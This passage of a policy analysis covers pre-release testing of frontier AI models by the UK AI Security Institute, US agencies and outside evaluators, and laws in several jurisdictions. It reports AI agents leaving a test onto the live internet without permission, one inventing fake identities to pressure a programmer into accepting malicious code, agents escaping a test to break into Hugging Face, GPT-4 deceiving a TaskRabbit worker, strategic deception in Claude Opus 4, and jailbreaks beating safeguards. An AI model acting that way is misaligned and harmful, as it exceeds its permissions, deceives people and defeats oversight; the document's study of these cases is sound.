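Whether a developer needs to go through the White House depends on its goal. An American developer that wants to sell a leading closed model has had good reason since June to obtain at least the administration's tacit consent. A developer that wants to release an open model does not need to go through the framework, and a Chinese one has even less reason to. The easiest way around the framework for an American developer might be to publish its weights, but it would then give away what it hopes to sell, unless its business already rests on open models.

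Another bypass is to launch without asking. Anthropic did this in one of the two cases from June, and the controls on its models lasted 18 days. In the other, OpenAI waited, and 12 days passed between its limited preview and the report that it could launch widely. OpenAI still had some users during its wait, while Anthropic had to turn its two models off completely. This comparison suggests that waiting is less disruptive. It is weak evidence because the models and the companies' relations with the administration differed, but other developers have little else to base a decision on.

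The administration passes the third test because it has refused and enforced the refusal. This power comes from the Commerce Department's authority over exports, so it is stronger against a product on sale than against research, and a court could still narrow it.

On the fourth test, the White House is strong inside the government but weaker outside it. It can move a task from one agency to another, as it did when it gave the NSA the benchmark. But Congress could replace the whole arrangement with a statute, and a later president could revoke the order. It is also unclear whether the White House is a single holder. The NSA decides which models count, the Commerce Department controls exports, various officials share the review, and the task force wants the incident reports. A developer could face several refusals, or look for the official most likely to agree, much as suppliers to the TSR.2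 went over the prime contractor's head. While the framework stays secret, officials can change its terms without anyone outside the process noticing.

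## Can Britain's AI Security Institute keep early access without legal power?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more money than its American counterpart and still publishes results, but it has no legal right to see a model or stop one. For almost three years it saw new models early because developers agreed to show them. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test first, and Anthropic launched at least one model British testers had not seen. Washington reportedly dropped the request in October.

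### A promise made at Bletchley

The British government set up the institute in November 2023, the month of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, developers agreed to submit new models for testing before release. The agreement was voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it.

Some companies were slow to provide the access they had promised. In 2024 the House of Commons science committee raised concerns about Politico reports that the institute could not get some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name any developer that withheld access, in a statement republished by Wired-Gov, a site for official announcements. Naming companies would have slightly discouraged them from skipping the tests, but a developer willing to take the criticism could still have done so.

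The institute could offer developers skilled testing in return for early access. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American institute's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the British institute has attracted top technical people despite paying less than the private sector, and that its tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers would rather learn of a flaw privately before launch than have a criminal exploit it afterwards. In Emerson's terms, this gives the institute some power, though less if developers can get the same findings elsewhere.

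### Two models tested with the Americans

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. They examined each model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and compared them with those of other models. They also tried to break Claude's safeguards. Each team ran its own tests. They described the time available as limited and their findings as preliminary.

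Publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards in most of the American team's attempts, and the British team also got past them routinely. The American team tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best comparison model.

Both companies released their models anyway. The tests had no pass mark, and the institutes noted that other AI systems had similar weaknesses. To refuse a model on these findings, a tester would have needed a minimum standard for safeguards and the authority to enforce it.

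### What the tests have changed since

In 2025 the institute's findings helped Anthropic strengthen the classifiers that protect its models from jailbreaks, and in 2026 its staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. The companies' and the institute's accounts of this work describe fixes, but none describes a developer cancelling or postponing a release because of the institute's findings.

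The institute's best-known result of 2026 came partly from an accident in its own testing. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides users' identities. Staff then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking exercise and found that in ten of them, an AI agent had gone onto the live internet and acted against real people or organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

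In the exercise, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and they accepted that their design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, and that the institute no longer provides internet access as standard in its hacking tests.

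So the institute changed its procedure. By then, Mythos 5 had been on the market since June. Still, the institute learned something important about a leading model from the exercise and published it within a week of noticing the problem.

### September and October 2026

On 1 September, four weeks after that report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing because the model has relaxed safeguards. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it to AISI, though similar American organisations had received access (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). This was the first time Anthropic had released a model without submitting it to the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

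Three more models followed on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them.

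*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of who said what. An unnamed senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access at home and abroad. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model.

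The American official's description is hard to reconcile with earlier practice. The British institute had tested Fable before its launch in June, and in 2024 the two institutes had worked side by side. Perhaps American agencies had always gone first and nobody had objected, because the British institute still got its turn before release. Or the official may have presented a recent rule as an old one.

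On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the Telegraph credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

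Narayan gave a more guarded account the next day in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). It says the government had worked with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before release, in discussions that ran from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations in New York. The statement mentions neither the request nor its withdrawal. It also says that the institute, with more than 100 technical specialists, was now testing the latest models, but it names only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request, so this does little to confirm that those two had resumed providing early access.

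### Which models went untested?

The evidence is much better for one model than for the others.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | British test before launch? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved partners | No | The institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports after the launch |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports after the launch, with no confirmation from OpenAI |

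Even the reporting on the September launches is inconsistent. Kelly's (2026) headline is *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, but Kelly writes in the text that the institute would not get the models, although customers already had them by then. Neither company replied to Kelly's questions. OpenAI may have shown its models to the institute before the request arrived.

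The four launches went ahead without the British testing stage, and no report describes a developer delaying any of them to wait for it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. For Anthropic, the interruption began no later than the launch of Mythos 5.1, about 40 days before the reported reversal. Butcher writes that an order from the White House prompted Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody has published the date of the White House request. If it came after 1 September, something else must explain the first refusal.

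### Expertise or permission?

Anthropic's conduct gives some reason to doubt that the institute's expertise makes it hard to replace. If it did, developers would probably hold a launch until the British testers had finished, or at least complain when the White House told them to wait. Anthropic did neither in public. It had American organisations test Mythos 5.1 and apparently found them a good enough substitute. Anthropic may have thought a limited release to vetted partners had less need of a second opinion, but if the reports about Opus 5.5 are right, it went without the institute again three weeks later.

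Expertise could still have helped to restore access. A minister lobbying Washington has a better case if the testers find flaws that American agencies would miss, especially since the American institute is much smaller. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in the United States already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. But reports of the reversal mention only lobbying, not which arguments worked. Narayan may have offered something unrelated to AI testing.

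The other theory is that access lasts only as long as the developer's own government permits it. This fits the events of the autumn better. The White House objected, at least one company withheld a model, and access reportedly returned when the objection ended. The theory also fits Anthropic's announcement, which tied wider access to coordination with the American government.

Permission cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the institute struggled to get some models in 2024, when the companies themselves were reportedly reluctant. The White House also only had to make a request, not issue a legal order. Anthropic had declined a request in June, but the export-control directive that followed hurt the company and gave it a recent reason to go along in September.

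A third possibility is that Anthropic had grown wary of the institute, whose testers had just let a model reach real people and then made the incident public. No source says that this influenced the decision. In October the company published its own assessment of the incident alongside a separate report from the institute, which suggests that the two still had a working relationship. I would not rule out wariness as a minor factor, but the American request explains the decision with less guesswork.

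On this evidence, early access requires a willing developer and a US government that does not object. The institute's expertise helps persuade developers, but it cannot overcome an objection from Washington. In Washington, the institute had to rely on British ministers, who could plead its case but not compel an answer.

### Should Parliament make access compulsory?

British governments have been considering a law for years. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reports that in January 2025 ministers agreed with the science committee that AI needed its own legislation, and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill then in preparation. In July, an MP asked whether the AI Security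 Institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. That approach covers a hospital or bank using a model, but it does not give anyone a right to examine the model before the developer releases it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

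On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it far more broadly. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if it was based abroad. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused. Both readings could prove right, because much depends on rules that officials have not yet written.

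MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. It argues that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor the disclosure of incidents, and leaves open what happens when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee therefore lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap. A right to test alone would have let the British team test Claude 3.5 Sonnet without Anthropic's consent, but it would not have let them do anything about the weak safeguards they found.

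The government objects that Britain needs American models more than their makers need Britain. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory outside testing before release and warned against rules that could make the best American systems harder to get. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) relays the fear behind this position, that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models.

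Some evidence supports the worry. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the United Kingdom compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union, where AI rules are stricter. Britain had no compulsory testing, so its figure does not measure what a law requiring it would do. The European figure is a closer guide, though Europe differs from Britain in other ways. If AI rules explained the whole gap, copying Europe's would lead developers to delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred. That would matter little if those were minor products, but a great deal if they included the model a British bank needs to find its own security holes.

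A law would also have done less in September than its supporters might hope. Parliament can forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it would have had no British sales to lose. With Opus 5.5, a ban would have given the company a reason to argue with the White House, or to launch in America and make British customers wait. The second is easier. The committee itself notes that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction build most of the leading models.

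Compulsory access looks more useful against the problem of 2024, when companies were slow to give access and their own government was not reported to be blocking it. A developer that merely finds testing inconvenient would probably comply to keep its British customers. Britain would need an understanding with Washington to deal with a repeat of September 2026. The committee is seeking evidence on a global safety convention that Britain could pursue in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham has promised to use the presidency to seek common standards, but Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

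## Where does the law require a check before release?

China makes companies wait for officials before offering a chatbot to the public. The European Union and the American states with AI safety laws require developers to assess their models and report the risks, but let them decide when to launch. In Congress, the main safety bill and a rival draft from Anthropic would each give the government a way to stop a dangerous model, but would allow a release unless somebody intervened.

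### Drug approval

American drug law is a clear example of a compulsory check. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, so the drug stays off the market if the FDA does not act. The company pays for the trials and must show that the drug is safe and effective. Selling a drug without approval is a crime, and the government can ask a court to let it seize the stock.

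Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, and each time the 60-day period restarted. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell later withdrew its application. In 1962 Congress began requiring the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug, along with proof that the drug worked.

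Before 1962, Kelsey could refuse a drug, but she had to keep refusing to hold it off the market. Since then, a company has had to wait for the FDA's approval. There are still ways around this check. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA never reviewed, and some seriously ill patients can get drugs that are still in trials.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed something close to this for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Developers would need a licence before release and would have to prove that the system was suitable. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because the FDA judges a fixed substance against a named disease, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and its developer may change it every few weeks. There is also no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial for these models yet.

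The rules already enacted differ mainly in who makes the final decision:

| Rule | What must happen before release | Who decides | Penalty for going ahead regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Trials, then approval | The FDA | Prosecution, seizure |
| China's rules for public generative AI | Security assessment and filing | The internet regulator | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and fines under other laws |
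| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation and reduction of risks | The developer | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A published report on the model | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similar report | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

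### China's filing system

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot. The provider must assess the security of its service and file the result with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Filing works much like licensing, because officials review the application, first at the provincial level and then at the national level, and can send it back for changes.

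A 2024 technical standard sets out what reviewers look for. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that threatens state power or "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights and inaccuracy in sensitive uses. The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The limit on refusals means that a provider cannot pass simply by making its model avoid every political subject.

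The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. These totals show that companies can pass the check, but they count only successes, so they give little indication of how many companies gave up or how long they waited.

This check is an obligatory passage point for any company that wants Chinese consumers, and the regulator can refuse approval or rewrite the test. It applies only to public services, so a company that trains a model for research or for its own staff does not have to file. An app built on a model that has already passed goes through a lighter registration. The standard also focuses on the content of a model's answers, so a model with the hacking skills that alarmed officials in Washington in 2026 could do well on all three sets of questions.

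### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring.

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those it treats as posing "systemic risk", mostly because of how much compute was used to train them. Since August 2025, their developers have had to notify the European Commission, test the models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers don't need an official to approve the test results before they release a model.

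A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies outside the code must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way. Under the safety chapter, a developer decides whether its model's risks are acceptable and explains its decision in a report. The report is normally due at the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, by launch.

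The code also calls for independent external evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do without them if it looked early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators therefore does not have to delay a launch. The developer first decides whether an exception applies, though the AI Office can challenge its decision.

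In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. These powers go far beyond those of the American and British institutes, and they allow the Commission to refuse a model. But officials will normally use them after a release, and they have to step in to stop a model, as Kelsey had to step in to stop a drug under the 1938 law. A developer can also launch elsewhere first and in Europe later.

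Under the high-risk rules, for most of the listed uses, including hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, the company that makes the system must check it against the Act's requirements before sale and sign a declaration. No outside body examines these systems before sale, so the main deterrent to a careless check is the risk of a fine later. An outside body must check some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, unless the maker has fully applied official European standards. AI that forms part of a product such as a medical device or a lift goes through the inspection the product already needs, often by an outside body.

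None of these high-risk checks is in force yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

### California and New York

California came closer to requiring a check in 2024 than it has since. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, get a yearly outside audit. This was still weaker than drug approval, because developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who judged it badly.

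Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, while small models could be just as dangerous (Kiowa County Press). Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar criticism, that a fixed threshold would become outdated and might cover routine work while missing smaller models trained more efficiently. It finds that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

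California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Center Forward (2026), a Washington policy group. Developers must publish their report on a new model before or when they release it. The largest developers must also say how far they used third-party evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any.

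One provision of SB 53 could stop a release indirectly. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. For example, if a company's framework promises not to release a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon, the state can fine the company for releasing one. But the company sets the terms of this check, because it wrote the promise and can change it, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

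New York's legislature passed a stronger rule, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. As passed, the bill, like SB 1047, barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version dropped the ban and closely followed SB 53. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

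Illinois has since enacted a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for starting with reports but a weaker one for requiring nothing more, because a report published on launch day comes too late to help anyone prevent the launch.

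### The FRONTIER Act

The main safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report before or when it releases a new model.
- Large developers also follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
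- Very large developers also keep a licensed verification organisation, which continuously assesses whether they have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines "acceptable" much as a drug reviewer would. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

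The verifier cannot block a release, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

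Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer just inside the top tier, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would be more than twice its daily revenue. A company ten times that size might be able to afford the same fine, which would be about a fifth of its daily revenue. But wilful violations are also criminal, which makes ignoring an order unattractive to executives at any company.

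The bill would also limit the government's power by making its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could have kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for 18 days with a single provisional order, but it would have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. A determined administration might still cite another national security ground and use export controls, as the government did in June 2026.

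### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill's main test, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

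The harm thresholds are close to those of the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure differs. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model? | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the department asks |
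| What happens during the dispute? | An order can already be in force | The model stays available unless the court orders otherwise |
| Can officials update the standards? | Yes, by regulation | No, only Congress can |
| What happens to state frontier laws? | The act overrides them | The draft overrides them and also bars state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. But he considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

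The unexplained directive of June gives Anthropic some reason to want a judge involved. But the FRONTIER Act already provides for written reasons, time limits and judicial review. Anthropic's draft mainly adds protection in the first weeks, before a judge rules, and a model that poses an imminent danger could do its damage in those weeks.

The draft is also in tension with the company's earlier position. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI* describes Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which would let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". A risk could meet that threshold long before it became imminent. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that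 the company would revise it.

### What senators have asked for

Senators have not agreed on a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate's leaders for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also urged Congress to let states go further than federal law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

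In October two senators, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds, turned instead to the White House, writing to Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* says they asked for faster work on safety standards and for enough money and expertise at CAISSI, the American safety institute. They also wanted CAISSI and the Energy Department's national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified third parties adding to that work.

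Better-funded testers would find more problems, and the administration could fund some of this testing without a new safety law. But neither request would require developers to submit a model or wait for the result. Senators from both parties support more testing, whereas talks on a bill that included a power to block releases had broken down two weeks earlier.

### Removing a check before it starts

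Europe's postponement shows how a legislature can keep a required check from taking effect without repealing it. Companies that had put off preparing for August 2026 gained 16 months, while those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to. If companies come to expect further delays, fewer will prepare, and their lack of readiness then becomes an argument for the next delay. Postponement can also be reasonable, because a maker cannot easily check its system against unfinished technical standards, and the European standards were late.

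In the United States, the usual method is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress tried to suspend state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, by the legal research institute LawAI, says the provision would have eliminated almost all state rules aimed at AI and put nothing in their place. LawAI expected that any later attempt would have a chance only if it came with some real federal policy.

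President Trump kept pressing for a single national standard. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) notes that he issued an executive order to that end in December 2025, but argues that overriding state AI laws will take a compromise between the parties. One attempt was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. It would have overridden state laws for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. Law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that this could apply to all three state frontier laws. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said that Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers.

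The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. It also targets existing laws, according to the summary from Trahan's office, which lists SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law. General laws, rules for AI users, and laws protecting children would remain.

The bill's timing matters as much as its wording. Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks, and another official would still be writing the minimum requirements during the first 180 days. California's SB 53 already requires a framework, and if pre-emption began on enactment, that duty could lapse up to a year before its federal replacement started. If Congress had passed the bill in 2026, New York's rules might never have applied. Congress could avoid this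 by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

Pre-emption is also the main thing safety advocates can offer in a negotiation. Developers want one set of rules, so advocates can ask for a stronger federal check in return, but they can make that trade only once. Under Anthropic's draft, Congress would pre-empt the state laws and then have to pass another act each time the federal standards needed strengthening. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

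### Do compulsory checks protect large companies?

Compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can spread over more sales, so it may welcome a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. When the company published its framework in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that it wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Some in the industry also object to the cost of particular checks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about the auditing and data-sharing rules in the June draft.

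Anthropic's main reply is that the rules exempt small companies. It cited the exemptions for startups as one reason for endorsing SB 53, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the law on similar grounds. The June framework would apply to perhaps five companies, including Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer needs no framework or audit until it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, a threshold that excludes almost every startup.

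The smallest companies that are not exempt would still spend proportionally more on compliance. Suppose, for illustration, that a framework and audits cost $10 million a year, or $30 million over three years. That is 3 per cent of AI spending for a developer at the $1 billion threshold and 0.3 per cent for one that spends $10 billion. The bill partly offsets this difference by making only very large developers pay for continuous verification. On these figures, the cost would rarely decide whether a company could compete, though long delays or unpredictable refusals might.

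If Newsom was right that small models can be as dangerous as large ones, exempting small companies to protect competition also lets some dangerous models through. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder to correct, because officials could raise its size thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

The leaked draft gives some reason to doubt the accusation that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals. A company with that aim would ask for expensive checks and a regulator quick to refuse, but Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves and requires the government to win in court first. Anthropic looks more like it is protecting itself from the government than trying to shut out competitors, although self-interest could explain either.

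Defenders of a statute can also point out that a small company can read a published law and work out what it would have to do, but can't do the same with the White House's secret framework. In an August 2026 letter released by Sen. Warner's office (2026), a group of senators warned the administration that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models could make Chinese ones look cheaper and more predictable, and asked it to work with Congress on a public framework.

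## Do developers need outside evaluators, or do evaluators need developers?

Evaluators depend on developers far more than the reverse. An outside organisation can test a model before release only if the developer provides access, and it usually also needs free use of the model, confidential documents and permission to publish. In return the developer gets expert findings and some credibility, but it can release the model without either. In a 2026 comparison of nine leading developers, five had reported no outside testing of their main model before release.

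### From GPT-4 to risk reports

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. The testers found it ineffective at both. In one exercise, the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The testers could not train the model further to bring out its abilities, and they never had the version that OpenAI released.

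The team behind those tests became METR, an independent non-profit that mainly studies what AI agents can do on their own. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations that METR carried out with developers, the latest on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Apollo Research, founded in 2023, looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 contributions to system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Other evaluators specialise by subject, such as SecureBio in biology and Irregular in hacking.

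The clearest case of an evaluator objecting to a model came in May 2025. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo advised against releasing that version or using it inside the company. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in the later version it released. It is hard to tell how much Apollo's advice contributed, because Anthropic was running its own tests at the same time.

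Evaluators have since begun to review developers' arguments as well as their models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR's staff read the company's evidence, including passages hidden from the public, and judged whether it supported the conclusion.

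Outside evaluation gives a developer credibility it can't establish alone. Customers and officials have reason to doubt a company that vouches for its own product, and the company may be unwilling to publish the evidence that would convince them. Apollo Research points out that an independent reviewer can examine the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. OpenAI gives trust as one of its reasons for publishing outside assessments.

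### The terms of three evaluations

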